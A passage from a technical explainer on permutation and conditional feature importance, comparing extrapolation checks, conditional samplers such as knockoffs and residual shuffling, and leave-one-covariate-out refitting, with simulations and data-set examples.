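The main simulations had eight features and 500 rows, and the outcome was the sum of the features plus a little noise. Foote and Krizanc generated ten data sets per design and shuffled each feature 25 times, which gave 250 p-values per feature. They treated the forest's CFI as the true importance and judged its PFI against that. The table adds the exact scores the true regression function would receive, assuming the normally distributed features have variance 1.

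| Design | Features | Exact PFI | Exact CFI | p-values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One correlated pair | The pair (correlation 0.75) | 2 | 0.88 | 0.0001 to 0.0002 |
| | Six independent features | 0.17 | 0.17 | Median well above 0.5 |
| Points on a circle | The sine and cosine | 1 | 1 | Low, as for the correlated pair |
| Two equal blocks of three | Both blocks (correlation 0.75) | 2 | 0.71 | Low |
| | Two independent features | 2 | 2 | Median above 0.75 |
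| Two unequal blocks of three | First block (correlation 0.75) | 2 | 0.71 | Both quartiles at 0.0001 |
| | Second block (correlation 0.25) | 2 | 1.8 | Lower quartiles 0.315 to 0.343, upper 0.692 to 0.767 |

In the first design, the forest's PFI was far above its CFI for the correlated pair, and the test flagged both features. But the exact scores also differ by a factor of 2.3, so part of that gap isn't due to extrapolation.

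The circle is better evidence because its exact PFI and CFI are equal. The forest's PFI was again much higher than its CFI, so the difference must come from the fitted forest or from imperfect conditional shuffling. The test also detected the dependence, even though the correlation is zero.

With two equal blocks, PFI ranked the two independent features last among the eight, while CFI ranked them first. *TRIP* concludes that PFI put the most important features at the bottom, which is true if importance means CFI. By their coefficients, all eight features are equally important, and their exact PFI values are equal. The forest's PFI was still wrong because it ranked the correlated features above the independent ones, and the test flagged the features that were ranked too high.

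The test can miss weak dependence, as it did in the block with a correlation of 0.25. If a feature is independent of the others, its p-values should spread evenly between 0 and 1, with quartiles at 0.25 and 0.75, and the observed quartiles were close to these values. PFI was only slightly above CFI for these features, so missing the dependence did little harm. Foote and Krizanc still advise against a fixed cutoff of 0.05, because a small inflation can change the ranking when scores are close.

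They also applied the test to a public data set of 178 Italian wines with 13 features. They trained the forest to distinguish three grape varieties, using 75% of the wines. PFI exceeded CFI most for proline, flavonoids, color intensity and alcohol. The p-values for these four features were lower and varied less than those for proanthocyanins, malic acid and ash, where PFI was not much higher than CFI. Nobody knows the true importances, so the result shows only that the p-values are consistent with the gap between PFI and CFI.

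A low p-value does not prove that a score is inflated. Suppose that a forest in the running example never splits on $X_1$. Shuffling $X_1$ then leaves every row in its old leaf, so PFI is zero, which is correct for that forest. But the training rows in each leaf have values of $X_2$ close to that of the test row, and therefore values of $X_1$ close to its original value. The shuffled value is far from theirs, so the distance grows and the test flags the score even though it is correct.

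The distance also depends on units. A feature with values in the thousands can dominate the others, so the features should be on a common scale first. Because the measure relies on tree leaves, it does not apply directly to neural networks.

### Too many features for the test

The test fails as the number of features grows. A squared Euclidean distance sums one term per feature, and shuffling one feature directly changes only that feature's term. For two unrelated rows with features of equal variance, that term makes up 10% of the expected total with 10 features and 0.4% with 250. Noise from the other terms hides the change.

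Foote and Krizanc demonstrated this on data sets with 50, 100 or 150 rows and between 10 and 250 features, in correlated blocks of ten. As they added features, the p-values of dependent features rose toward those of independent ones. More rows helped only slightly. They also tried the Minkowski distance, which replaces the square and square root in the Euclidean formula with a $p$th power and $p$th root, including powers below 1, but no choice of $p$ fixed the test. *When fractional quasi p-norms concentrate* (2025) notes that earlier experiments with powers below 1 had mixed results. *Fractional norms and quasinorms do not help* (2020) found that small powers weaken the convergence of distances but don't prevent it.

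Their remedy is to reduce the number of features before training the forest. They use sparse principal component analysis, which replaces the features with a few weighted sums and sets most weights to zero so each sum stays interpretable. Unlike ordinary principal components, these sums can be correlated, so the analyst runs the test again on them. In simulated data with 150 features in six blocks, the six components had median p-values around 0.7, and the components' PFI and CFI largely agreed.

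The results were less clear for gene expression data from prostate cancer patients and healthy people. Foote and Krizanc kept the 630 most variable of 12,600 genes and reduced them to seven components, with 102 people for training and 34 for testing. Components 3 and 6 had the highest p-values and nearly equal PFI and CFI. Components 2, 4 and 7 had the lowest p-values, the largest gaps between PFI and CFI, and stronger correlations with the other components. With only 34 test rows, these differences are weak evidence at best. Reducing the genes to components also means that the scores describe groups of genes in a new forest, so the test can't show whether any single gene's score in the original forest is reliable.

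### Comparing predictions before and after shuffling

An analyst can check for extrapolation by plotting the model's predictions, with any model and any number of features. The plot compares the density of predictions on the shuffled rows with the density on the original rows, or on rows with conditional replacement values. Predictions far outside the plausible range of the outcome are a sign of extrapolation.

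Borgonovo and colleagues used such plots on the Boston Housing data, which describe 506 areas and their home values. Their linear regression with pairwise interactions had a test $R^2$ of 0.92. For ZN, the share of land zoned for large lots, PFI was about 220, more than two and a half times the variance of the outcome. The score was this high because free shuffling produced a heavy tail of extreme predictions, which is unsurprising in a model that multiplies features together. When they restricted the replacement values with a method based on a Gaussian transformation, the tail shrank and the score fell to 0.72.

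This plot is nearly useless for a random forest. A regression forest averages training outcomes, so its predictions stay within the range of those outcomes however badly it extrapolates. The wrong predictions in the earlier forest example all lie within that range, so a density plot would look normal. Borgonovo and colleagues saw little effect of extrapolation in their forest's plots, but better evidence for a small effect is that the forest's PFI and restricted scores differed much less than those of the other models.

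A change in the density of the predictions also doesn't prove that anything is wrong. In the running example, shuffling lowers the variance of the predictions from 3.8 to 2. If the correlation were −0.9, shuffling would raise it from 0.2 to 2. The model is exactly right in both cases. Impossible predictions, such as negative house prices, are therefore a more reliable warning than a change in density.

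### Comparing the marginal and conditional scores

An analyst who has a rough conditional sampler can also compute both the permutation and conditional permutation scores, and treat a large gap between them as a warning that the permutation score may rest on extrapolation. But according to *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020), conditional scores need a different interpretation, and a gap can appear when nothing is wrong, as in the running example.

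Borgonovo and colleagues reran Hooker and Mentch's ten-feature experiment, in which the two linked features have an exact PFI of 0.167 and, at a correlation of 0.9, an exact CFI of 0.033. The PFI of these features stayed near 0.167 for the fitted linear regression and neural network but rose for the forest. Borgonovo and colleagues use the exact CFI as the ground truth, so all three models' scores appear inflated, but only the forest's scores are inflated relative to the exact PFI.

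A fairer comparison allows for the gap that dependence alone creates. Khan and colleagues show that if $X_j$ enters the true regression function as a separate linear term, then

$$\mathrm{CFI}_j=(1-R_j^2)\,\mathrm{PFI}_j,$$

where $R_j^2$ is the share of the variance of $X_j$ that the other features explain. The analyst should then compare PFI with $\mathrm{CFI}_j/(1-R_j^2)$. In the running example this is $0.38/0.19=2$, and the discrepancy disappears. In the Boston neural network, the PFI of RAD, a measure of highway access, was about four times its restricted score. An $R^2$ of 0.75 would be enough to explain that. The 300-fold gap for ZN in the linear regression would require an $R^2$ of 0.997. Both figures are rough guides, because neither model is a sum of separate linear terms.

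The rescaled comparison can also reveal scores that are too low, which a search for large gaps between PFI and CFI would miss. Khan and colleagues trained XGBoost, a widely used method that builds trees in sequence, on simulated data in which $X_1$ and $X_5$ had a correlation of 0.9 and an exact PFI of 8 each. With 5,000 training rows, the average PFI estimates were 2.27 for $X_1$ and 9.66 for $X_5$. With 50,000 rows, they were 5.55 and 8.15. The researchers attribute the low scores of $X_1$ to its interaction with another feature. The exact CFI of $X_1$ is 1.52, so an analyst who compared it with the PFI estimate from 5,000 rows would see a small gap and might trust a PFI that is less than a third of its true value.

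Rescaling magnifies errors in the estimated CFI when features are strongly dependent. In the simulation with an $R^2$ of 0.93, the exact CFI was 0.53, but XGBoost's average estimate was 0.12 with 1,000 training rows and 0.42 with 50,000. Dividing by $1-R^2$ multiplies such errors by about 15. The rescaled scores were still closer to the exact PFI than the scores from shuffling were, but they did not reach it even with 50,000 rows.

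## Drawing replacement values that respect the other features

In the running example, an analyst could draw conditional replacement values for $X_1$ by multiplying $x_2$ by 0.9 and adding normal noise with variance 0.19. With real data, nobody knows the distribution of a feature given the others, so a conditional sampler has to estimate it. Some samplers shuffle values among similar rows, while others predict the feature from the rest and redraw only the unpredictable part. Each is correct only if its assumption about how the features depend on one another holds.

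### Shuffling within a forest's own cells

Strobl and colleagues designed their sampler for random forests, whose trees already divide up the feature space.

1. Choose the features to condition on.
2. In one tree, collect every value at which the tree splits any of these features. Extend each split across the whole feature space, so that the splits form a grid of cells.
3. Take the rows outside this tree's training sample, and shuffle $X_j$ only among rows in the same cell.
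4. Subtract the tree's loss before the shuffle from its loss afterwards.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for every tree and average the results.

The draws are correct if $X_j$ is independent of the conditioning features within each cell. But the trees place their splits to predict the outcome, not $X_j$, so the cells may be too wide where the dependence is strong. The score then falls between CFI and PFI. In the running example, shuffling $X_1$ within equally filled cells of $X_2$ gives 0.97 with two cells, 0.61 with four and 0.47 with eight, while the correct CFI is 0.38.

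Very small cells cause the opposite error. A random shuffle within a cell leaves one row in its original place on average, so a cell with $m$ rows loses $1/m$ of its expected score. A cell with two rows loses half its score, and a cell with one row contributes nothing.

Debeer and Strobl revised the first step. The older R package, party, tests each feature for association with $X_j$ and conditions on it if one minus the p-value exceeds a threshold $s$. With the default $s=0.2$, even a feature unrelated to $X_j$ has an 80% chance of being included. For two continuous features, the test detects only linear relations, so it can miss a feature that is the square of another. In large samples it also detects trivial correlations.

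The permimp package chooses which features to condition on separately for each tree. It cuts every feature into categories at that tree's split points and applies a chi-squared test, which can detect any kind of dependence between categories. The default threshold of 0.95 corresponds to a p-value below 0.05. In its developers' simulations, permimp's scores varied less from sample to sample than those of the older software, and on a data set of 310 peptides it ran more than ten times faster.

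At a threshold of $s=1$, the method conditions on nothing and returns PFI. At $s=0$, it conditions on every feature in the tree, which can leave so few rows per cell that all scores fall close to zero. Debeer and Strobl found that lowering the threshold below 0.8 shrank the scores without changing their relative pattern. They recommend computing the scores at several thresholds and choosing higher thresholds for larger samples.

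### Shuffling within subgroups found by a separate tree

Molnar, König and colleagues (2020), in *Model-agnostic Feature Importance and Effects with Dependent Features*, also shuffle within groups, but they find the groups with a tree built for that purpose, so the method works with any prediction model.

1. On the training data, fit a decision tree that predicts $X_j$ from the other features.
2. Send each test row down the tree. Rows that reach the same leaf form a subgroup.
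3. Shuffle $X_j$ within each subgroup and compute the rise in loss there.
4. Average the subgroup scores, weighted by their numbers of rows.

This method again assumes that $X_j$ is independent of the other features within each group, but the splits are now chosen to capture how $X_j$ depends on those features. An ordinary regression tree splits where the mean of $X_j$ changes, so it misses features that affect only the spread of $X_j$. Molnar and colleagues therefore prefer transformation trees, which model the whole distribution. Both kinds of tree approximate a smooth relation in steps, so some correlation remains inside every leaf, as it does in the cells of the running example.

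Unlike with the other samplers, the analyst can read the conditioning off the tree. Each subgroup has a rule, such as "$x_2$ below 0.5", and its own importance score. If $X_j$ is independent of the other features, unnecessary splits do not change the expected scores, but the scores of small subgroups are noisier.

### Shuffling regression residuals

In *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations*, Chamma, Engemann and Thirion (2023) split each value of $X_j$ into a part predicted from the other features and a remainder, and shuffle only the remainder.

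1. Fit a regression model, for example a random forest, that predicts $X_j$ from the other features.
2. For each test row, compute the prediction $\hat x_{ij}$ and the residual $x_{ij}-\hat x_{ij}$.
3. Shuffle the residuals across rows.
4. Use the row's own prediction plus its new residual as the replacement value.
5. Compute the rise in loss, and average over repeated shuffles.

In the running example, the regression predicts $0.9x_2$ and the residuals have variance 0.19, so the method reproduces the CFI of 0.38.

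According to *Conditional Feature Importance revisited* (Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion, 2026), for this to work, $X_j$ must equal a function of the other features plus a remainder that is independent of them. Normally distributed features satisfy this. If the regression also converges to the right function as the data grow, the replacement values converge to correct conditional draws.

The condition fails when the spread of the residuals depends on the other features. Wang, Katta and colleagues (2026) construct such a case in *LUCID*, a paper on importance scores for individual rows. $X_2$ is standard normal and, given $X_2=x_2$, $X_1$ has mean zero and standard deviation $|x_2|$. The regression predicts zero for every row, so the residuals equal $X_1$ and shuffling them is the same as shuffling $X_1$ freely. For the model $f=x_1$, the correct score of a row is $x_1^2+x_2^2$, but residual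 shuffling gives $x_1^2+1$. Both average to 2 across rows, so the overall score is right although the row scores are wrong.

That cancellation depends on the model. If the true function and the model are both $x_1x_2$, the correct CFI is 6 and residual shuffling gives 4. An analyst can check for this problem by plotting the residuals against the prediction and each of the other features.

A second failure occurs when the regression fits noise. If a flexible model is applied to the same rows it was trained on, its residuals are too small and the scores shrink. Chamma and colleagues suggest fitting the forest on the test set, while Molnar and colleagues recommend fitting every sampler on the training data, which avoids this error.

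*Pitfalls of Permutation Feature Importance (PFI) on the California Housing Dataset*, an example from the Python library HiDimStat, demonstrates the method. It sums three columns and adds noise to make a spurious feature, which joins the eight real ones. A neural network predicts house prices with an average $R^2$ of 0.763. In a t-test over five data splits, PFI is significantly positive for the spurious feature, but CFI with residual shuffling is not. The example suits the method unusually well because the spurious feature is a linear function of the others plus independent noise.

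### Knockoffs and the Watson-Wright test

Swapping any set of features with their knockoffs, the synthetic copies mentioned earlier, must leave the joint distribution of originals and knockoffs unchanged. The knockoffs must also add no information about the outcome once the original features are known. The most common construction, called second-order, matches only means, variances and correlations. It is exact if the features are jointly normal.

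Watson and Wright use knockoffs to test whether a feature improves a model's predictions given the others.

1. Train the model, and generate a knockoff for each feature under study.
2. For each test row, compute $\Delta_i$, the loss with the knockoff minus the loss with the original value.
3. Divide the mean of the $\Delta_i$ by its standard error, and apply a one-sided t-test.

For small samples, an exact test replaces the t-test. It randomly swaps the labels "original" and "knockoff" within rows, and the p-value is the share of swaps that produce a mean at least as large as the observed one.

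They simulated 10,000 data sets with ten features and four kinds of model. The test kept the false positive rate at the intended 5%, and for continuous outcomes it lacked power only when a linear model was fitted to non-linear data. But the features were normally distributed, so second-order knockoffs were correct by design. Watson and Wright warn that the test generally fails to control the false positive rate if the knockoffs are poor. Chamma and colleagues add that even a relatively small error in the knockoffs' distribution can cause large errors in the result.

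Knockoffs are better for testing whether an effect exists than for measuring its size. The two conditions do not require a knockoff to be independent of its original given the other features. An exact copy of the data satisfies both conditions, but its score is always zero. Software therefore makes the knockoffs as different from the originals as the conditions allow. In the running example, if both features are treated alike, this gives a score of 0.40 instead of 0.38. With normal features and a linear effect, the knockoff score can be up to twice the CFI.

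### Transforming to normal scores first

Borgonovo and colleagues noticed that residual shuffling can also produce impossible values. For example, if two strongly correlated features lie between 0 and 1, shuffling may add a residual of 0.1 to a prediction of 0.95, giving 1.05. They address this by transforming the features before the regression.

1. Replace each value with the standard normal quantile that corresponds to its rank. The median becomes 0, for example, and the value at the 97.5th percentile becomes 1.96.
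2. Regress the transformed $X_j$ on the other transformed features.
3. Shuffle the residuals and add them to the predictions.
4. Convert each result back to the value of $X_j$ with the matching rank in the data.

They prove that the draws are correct if the features follow a Gaussian copula, that is, if they are jointly normal after step 1. Every replacement value stays within the observed range, so when the method fails, it produces implausible combinations of values rather than impossible individual values. For the points on a circle described earlier, the regression in step 2 predicts zero everywhere, so the method reduces to ordinary shuffling.

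Borgonovo and colleagues tested this sampler, and a version that generates knockoffs from the transformed features, on Hooker and Mentch's ten-feature simulation. The table gives their true conditional scores for the two settings of the correlation between $X_1$ and $X_2$.

| Feature | Coefficient | True score at correlation 0 | True score at correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$, $X_2$ | 1 | 0.1667 | 0.0332 |
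| $X_3$, $X_4$, $X_5$ | 1 | 0.1667 | 0.1756 |
| $X_6$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $X_7$ | 0.5 | 0.0417 | 0.0438 |
| $X_8$ | 0.8 | 0.1067 | 0.1124 |
| $X_9$ | 1.2 | 0.2400 | 0.2528 |
| $X_{10}$ | 1.5 | 0.3750 | 0.3950 |

The scores of $X_3$ to $X_{10}$ should be the same in both columns, because these features are independent of everything else. Borgonovo and colleagues estimated the values numerically, and those at correlation 0.9 came out about 5% too high. The drop for $X_1$ and $X_2$ is real. Their conditional score is lower than that of $X_7$, whose coefficient is half as large.

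At correlation 0, the scores of all three fitted models matched the true ones. At 0.9, the linear regression and neural network scores almost exactly matched the true values with the new sampler and were close with the knockoff version. The random forest's scores varied more, but its errors may not come from the sampler, because the forest also predicted less accurately, with an $R^2$ of 0.85 against 0.99 for the other two models. The simulation links $X_1$ and $X_2$ by a Gaussian copula, as the method assumes.

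There is no such guarantee for the Boston housing data. In the linear regression, the new sampler cut the score of ZN (land zoned for large lots) from about 220 to 0.72, as described earlier, and the score of the crime rate from about 95 to 0.65. Highway access and property tax, which had ranked behind ZN, became the most important features, as they were in the neural network.

But the knockoff version gave ZN a score of 54, which is 75 times the other conditional score of 0.72. The two scores should be similar if the Gaussian copula is correct and both samplers are well estimated, so at least one score is badly wrong. The transformation is a likely cause, because ZN is zero in about three-quarters of the areas and ranks cannot turn a column with so many ties into a normal variable. The fall from 220 is good evidence of extrapolation, but 0.72 is not a reliable estimate of ZN's conditional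 importance.

### Choosing among the samplers

Molnar and colleagues compared several samplers in simulations where they knew the true conditional score. The outcome was the sum of ten features plus the product of $X_1$ and $X_2$, and $X_1$ depended on the other features in a different way in each design. They used the true function as the model, so all errors came from the sampler or the limited number of test rows. They fitted the sampler on two-thirds of the rows. The table shows the mean squared error of the score of $X_1$ over 1,000 repetitions. The residual method closely resembles Chamma and colleagues' sampler and also uses a forest.

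| How $X_1$ depends on the others | Rows | Features | Subgroups | Residuals | Knockoffs | Free shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linearly on one feature | 300 | 10 | 4.30 | 3.64 | 2.03 | 44.83 |
| | 300 | 90 | 5.26 | 17.53 | 11.63 | 45.36 |
| | 3,000 | 10 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.63 | 37.40 |
| Linearly on nine features | 300 | 90 | 2,896 | 2,141 | 6,608 | 2,989 |
| | 3,000 | 10 | 901 | 141 | 811 | 1,548 |
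| | 3,000 | 90 | 1,041 | 438 | 185 | 1,600 |
| In jumps, with changing spread | 3,000 | 10 | 1.00 | 145 | 627 | 1,156 |

In the first design, the true score is 4 and free shuffling gives 10 on average. With 3,000 rows, all three conditional samplers come close to the true score. With 300 rows, even the best sampler is typically off by about 1.4, partly because there are only 100 test rows.

No sampler was best in every setting. Subgroups did best when $X_1$ changed in jumps, which a tree can reproduce exactly. They did poorly when $X_1$ depended on nine features at once, because a tree needs many splits to approximate even one straight line. The table omits the forest's own cells because they require a forest. With 3,000 rows, these cells gave scores that were consistently too low, even when the features were independent.

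Wang and colleagues more recently compared methods on scores for individual rows, which are harder to estimate. When $X_1$ depended on an interaction between other features, the subgroup method did no better than free shuffling, with mean squared errors of 83.3 and 83.1. Residual shuffling had an error of 1.8, or 4.3 after the Gaussian transformation. Their own sampler, which estimates the entire conditional distribution with sums of Bayesian trees, had an error of 0.4. It had the best average rank over five designs, but fitting it takes a lot of computation.

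The choice of sampler also depends on the feature types and the available computation. Burk and colleagues offer four kinds in their R package. The Gaussian sampler is fast but handles only continuous features. Conditional inference trees, which choose splits by significance tests, also handle categorical features. Adversarial random forests, which learn to generate realistic rows, handle both types too and are more flexible, but they need more computation. Knockoff samplers, the fourth kind, are less common for mixed data.

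### Twice the total Sobol' index

As noted earlier, CFI is twice the total Sobol' index under squared loss if the model is the true regression function. Reyero Lobo and colleagues show how to estimate the index directly. Instead of computing the loss for each replacement value separately, they draw $m$ values for each row, average the model's $m$ predictions, and compute the loss of the average. If both the model and the sampler converge to the truth, the resulting score converges to

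$$\Big(1+\frac1m\Big)\times\text{total Sobol' index}.$$

In the running example, averaging $m$ independent draws shrinks only the half of the score that comes from noise in the replacement value. The score is $0.19+0.19/m$, which is 0.38 for a single draw and about 0.192 for 100 draws. Multiplying by $m/(m+1)$ gives 0.19 for every $m$.

More draws make the estimate of a real effect more precise but weaken the protection against false positives described next. The factor of two applies only to squared loss, so halving a CFI computed from cross-entropy does not generally give the corresponding index.

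### What double robustness guarantees

Suppose that $X_j$ adds nothing about the outcome once the other features are known. Reyero Lobo and colleagues prove that its estimated CFI then goes to zero as the data grow if either of two conditions holds:

- the sampler converges to the correct conditional distribution, whatever the model;
- the model stops depending on $X_j$, whatever the sampler.

They call this property double robustness, a term from causal inference for estimates that remain valid even if one of two models is wrong. The proof also requires technical conditions. For example, the loss must be continuous and, in the first case, bounded.

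A variant of the running example makes the mechanism visible. Let $Y=X_2+\varepsilon$, so that $X_1$ is useless given $X_2$, and let the fitted model be $ax_1+bx_2$. The sampler shuffles residuals but uses a slope of $c$ where the correct slope is 0.9. The expected score of $X_1$ is

$$2a\,(c-0.9)\,(ac+b-1).$$

The score is zero if the model ignores $X_1$ ($a=0$) or if the sampler's slope is correct. If the model and the sampler are both slightly wrong, their errors multiply. With $a=0.1$, $b=0.9$ and $c=0.8$, the score is 0.0004. Free shuffling corresponds to $c=0$ and gives 0.018. Chamma and colleagues show that the error from free shuffling does not disappear in a larger test set, because the fitted coefficients stay the same. With enough test rows, a significance test based on PFI will therefore flag the useless feature as important.

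The second condition adds little protection, because free shuffling also gives zero importance to a feature the model ignores. In one of Reyero Lobo and colleagues' simulations, PFI correctly gave the useless features no importance. When the model does use a useless feature, as the forests of Strobl and colleagues did with $X_4$, the guarantee depends on the sampler alone.

For a feature with a real effect, there is no such guarantee. In the original running example with the correct model, a sampler with slope $c$ gives a score of $0.38+2(c-0.9)^2$. A slope of 0.6 gives 0.56, almost 50% above the true CFI of 0.38. Even with a perfect sampler, the score can still mislead if the model is wrong. For the two near-optimal models from the extrapolation example, $1.5x_1+0.5x_2$ and $0.5x_1+1.5x_2$, the conditional scores of $X_1$ are 0.57 and 0.19. Conditional sampling reduces the ratio between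 the two models' scores from about 8 under PFI to 3.

Even if a useless feature's score tends to zero, its p-value may not be valid. Chamma and colleagues divide the mean score by its standard deviation and compare the result with a normal distribution. Reyero Lobo and colleagues object that the variation in the score also vanishes for a useless feature, so the ratio need not be normal. They propose a Wilcoxon test, which compares the ranks of the paired losses. Its false-positive rate is at most the chosen level plus the total variation distance between the estimated and the correct conditional distributions. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. The bound is useful only if the distance is small, and nobody can compute the distance with real data.

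### Where conditional scores break down

Even a perfect sampler gives low scores to features that duplicate each other. In the running example with a correlation of 0.99, each feature has a CFI of only 0.04, although the outcome depends on little else. Dropping both because of their low scores would ruin the model. Replacing the two together, with pairs drawn independently of the outcome, gives a group score of 7.96. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in a model of hourly bicycle rentals. During the day, the joint score of temperature, humidity and season was well above the sum of their separate scores, mostly because temperature and season are so closely related.

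Small or wide data sets also cause problems because they contain too little information to learn the conditional distribution. In Molnar and colleagues' hardest design, with 300 rows and 90 features, knockoffs had more than twice the error of free shuffling. When Wang and colleagues added up to 20 irrelevant features to their designs, error rose sharply for adversarial random forests, which estimate the joint distribution of all features, but barely changed for a method that models only $X_1$ given the rest. Computing time can also be prohibitive. Watson and Wright needed about 49 hours to generate knockoffs for 13,064 genes.

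Researchers disagree about how much sampler error matters in ordinary data. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026) concludes that it is not the limiting factor in practice, because predicting features from one another is generally easier than predicting the outcome. In *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), which studies a related importance measure, a Gaussian-copula sampler fitted with 500 rows did as well as the exact distribution. But that simulation had only five features, and the copula model was correctly specified. Reyero Lobo and colleagues cite evidence that Gaussian samplers perform poorly in practice because correlations are hard to estimate. The optimistic results are most convincing for data with few features and simple dependence between them.

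A sampler is itself a model, so an analyst can check it like any other. Molnar and colleagues compare rows containing replacement values with untouched held-out rows, using the maximum mean discrepancy, which measures how much two samples differ across all features jointly. A large discrepancy means that the replacement values do not fit their rows, but a small one does not show that the sampler works, because a sampler that returned every original value would also pass this check and would give every feature a score of zero. The replacement values must also differ from the originals as much as two real cases with the same other features would differ from each other. This is hardest to verify when few rows resemble each other, and the sampler is also most likely to be wrong then.

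## Removing a feature and refitting the model

An analyst can avoid both implausible rows and conditional samplers by retraining the model without the feature. This method is usually called leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO), and it takes one extra training run per feature. If the new model predicts almost as well as the old one, the other features can supply most of what the missing one contributed. Two variants keep the column but fill it with uninformative values before training.

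### Three ways to refit

Let $f$ be the model trained on the original data. Drop-and-refit trains a model $f^{-j}$ without column $j$. Shuffle-and-refit trains $f^{\pi,j}$ after shuffling column $j$ in the training data, and condition-and-refit trains $f^{c,j}$ after replacing that column with conditional draws. Each score is the rise in average loss on untouched rows:

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{Drop}_j&=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big[L(y_i,f^{-j}(x_{i,-j}))-L(y_i,f(x_i))\big],\\
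\mathrm{Shuffle}_j&=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big[L(y_i,f^{\pi,j}(x_i))-L(y_i,f(x_i))\big],\\
\mathrm{Condition}_j&=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big[L(y_i,f^{c,j}(x_i))-L(y_i,f(x_i))\big].
\end{aligned}$$

Hooker and colleagues print the losses in the opposite order, although they describe an increase in loss.

In the running example, the best model without $X_1$ is $1.9x_2$. Its loss is $\sigma^2+0.19$, so the drop-and-refit score is 0.19. A shuffled or conditionally drawn $X_1$ carries no information about $Y$ beyond what $X_2$ provides, so with enough data the other two variants produce the same model and score. The CFI is 0.38, twice as large. For any true regression function under squared loss, all three refit scores equal the total Sobol' index, which is half of CFI.

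For a linear model fitted by least squares, the algebra is short. Split $x_{ij}$ into its linear prediction from the other features and a residual $\delta_{ij}$. When the analyst drops feature $j$, the remaining coefficients adjust to absorb the predictable part, so the model loses only $\hat\beta_j\delta_{ij}$ in each row. The residuals of the full model are uncorrelated with every feature, so there is no cross term, and on the training rows

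$$\mathrm{Drop}_j=\hat\beta_j^2\,\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\delta_{ij}^2 .$$

The other two refit scores differ from this only by a term that goes to zero as the sample size grows. If the features depend on each other linearly, the average of $\delta_{ij}^2$ estimates the conditional variance of $X_j$, and CFI is again twice the refit score.

The paper is inconsistent about this factor of two. Its general theorem sets CFI equal to the refit scores, which is true only if the model averages its predictions over many draws before computing the loss. Its linear theorem doubles the shuffle-and-refit and condition-and-refit scores, but in the proof both equal the drop-and-refit score.

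For losses other than squared loss, the ratio need not be constant. Suppose $Y$ is a fair coin flip, $X_1$ reveals the result, and a perfect model assigns probability 1 to the correct result. Replacing $X_1$ makes the model assign probability 0 to the correct result in half the rows, so CFI under cross-entropy is infinite. A model refitted without $X_1$ predicts 0.5 every time, and its loss is only $\log 2\approx0.69$ higher than the original model's.

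### Ten features and bicycle rentals

Hooker and Mentch computed CFI and the three refit scores on their ten-feature simulation, using a random forest, a neural network and a linear regression. All four scores ranked the features in the same order for all three models, apart from simulation noise. When features 1 and 2 had a correlation of 0.9, their scores fell, which is correct because the exact scores fall too. Ordinary shuffling, by contrast, had raised their scores in the forest and the network. The comparison used just ten simulated data sets of 200 rows each, and it shows only ranks.

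Hooker and Mentch also trained a random forest to predict the logarithm of hourly bicycle rentals from 14 features. Temperature ranked among the important features by the forest's ordinary permutation score but low under shuffle-and-refit. They warn that an analyst who screens features by the ordinary score might keep temperature and discard the year, which could harm later analysis.

Temperature's low rank after refitting doesn't show how much of its high rank in the original forest came from extrapolation. The data set also records a "feels-like" temperature and the season, from which a refitted forest can recover most of the lost information. Temperature would therefore score low after refitting even if the original forest extrapolated perfectly. The low rank also doesn't mean that weather has little effect on cycling.

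### Removing correlated features together

As with CFI, two strongly correlated features can both look unimportant after refitting. In the running example with a correlation of 0.99, dropping either feature alone raises the loss by 0.02, but dropping both raises it by 3.98. The most reliable check for this problem that Hooker and colleagues know of is to remove the features together, or to shuffle them together and then refit.

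Single-feature scores cannot replace the joint score. For a linear model in which the pair is independent of the other features, removing both raises the loss by

$$\operatorname{Var}(\beta_1X_1+\beta_2X_2)=\beta_1^2+\beta_2^2+2\beta_1\beta_2c,$$

where both features have variance 1 and $c$ is their correlation. With $c=0.9$ and both coefficients equal to 1, the joint score is 3.8. If the second coefficient is $-1$ instead, the joint score is 0.2. The drop-and-refit score of each feature is 0.19 in both cases, and PFI is 2 in both cases, so neither gives any hint of the difference.

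Checking every pair of features takes many training runs (91 for the 14 bicycle features), so analysts usually need to choose groups in advance. *Correcting Variable Importance Scored by Random Forests* forms these groups from correlations between features at a fixed value of the outcome. It removes the features correlated with $X_j$, trains one forest with $X_j$ and one without it, and scores $X_j$ by the difference in accuracy. One of its examples classifies wheat seeds by seven measurements. The ordinary score of compactness was nearly zero because compactness is a function of area and perimeter, which were also in the data. The new method gave compactness a small positive score and substantially raised the scores of area, perimeter and groove length.

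This method measures something different from joint removal. In the running example, $X_1$ scores 3.61 when $X_2$ is removed first, and $X_2$ scores 3.61 when $X_1$ is removed first. These scores add up to 7.22, although the pair has a joint score of only 3.8. The method also gives credit to features that merely stand in for others. If $Y=X_2+\varepsilon$, then $X_1$ scores 0.81 despite adding nothing to $X_2$. The grouping rule can fail too. When $\sigma^2$ is about 0.21 in the running example, the two features are uncorrelated at any fixed value of $Y$, so the method would not group them.

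In the same paper, forests had nearly the same accuracy on several data sets whether a single feature was dropped or shuffled before refitting. With three or more features, shuffling reduced accuracy more than dropping did. Each split in a forest considers only a few randomly chosen features, so when many columns are shuffled, all the candidates at a split may be noise. The importance measured by shuffling a group and refitting then includes the effect of this extra noise as well as the lost information.

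### When useless features help a forest

Mentch and Hooker originally shuffled features instead of dropping them so that both forests would have the same number of columns, which makes their predictions easier to compare statistically. Hooker and colleagues later found that significance tests based on this comparison can produce too many false positives. They extended the ten-feature model with useless features, each correlated at 0.7 with one of the original ten, and tested whether the useless group improved predictions. A valid test at the 5% level should give a false positive in about 5% of trials. Shuffling and refitting gave a rate well above 5% in many settings, particularly with many useless features. The rate stayed near 5% with correct conditional draws or second-order knockoffs.

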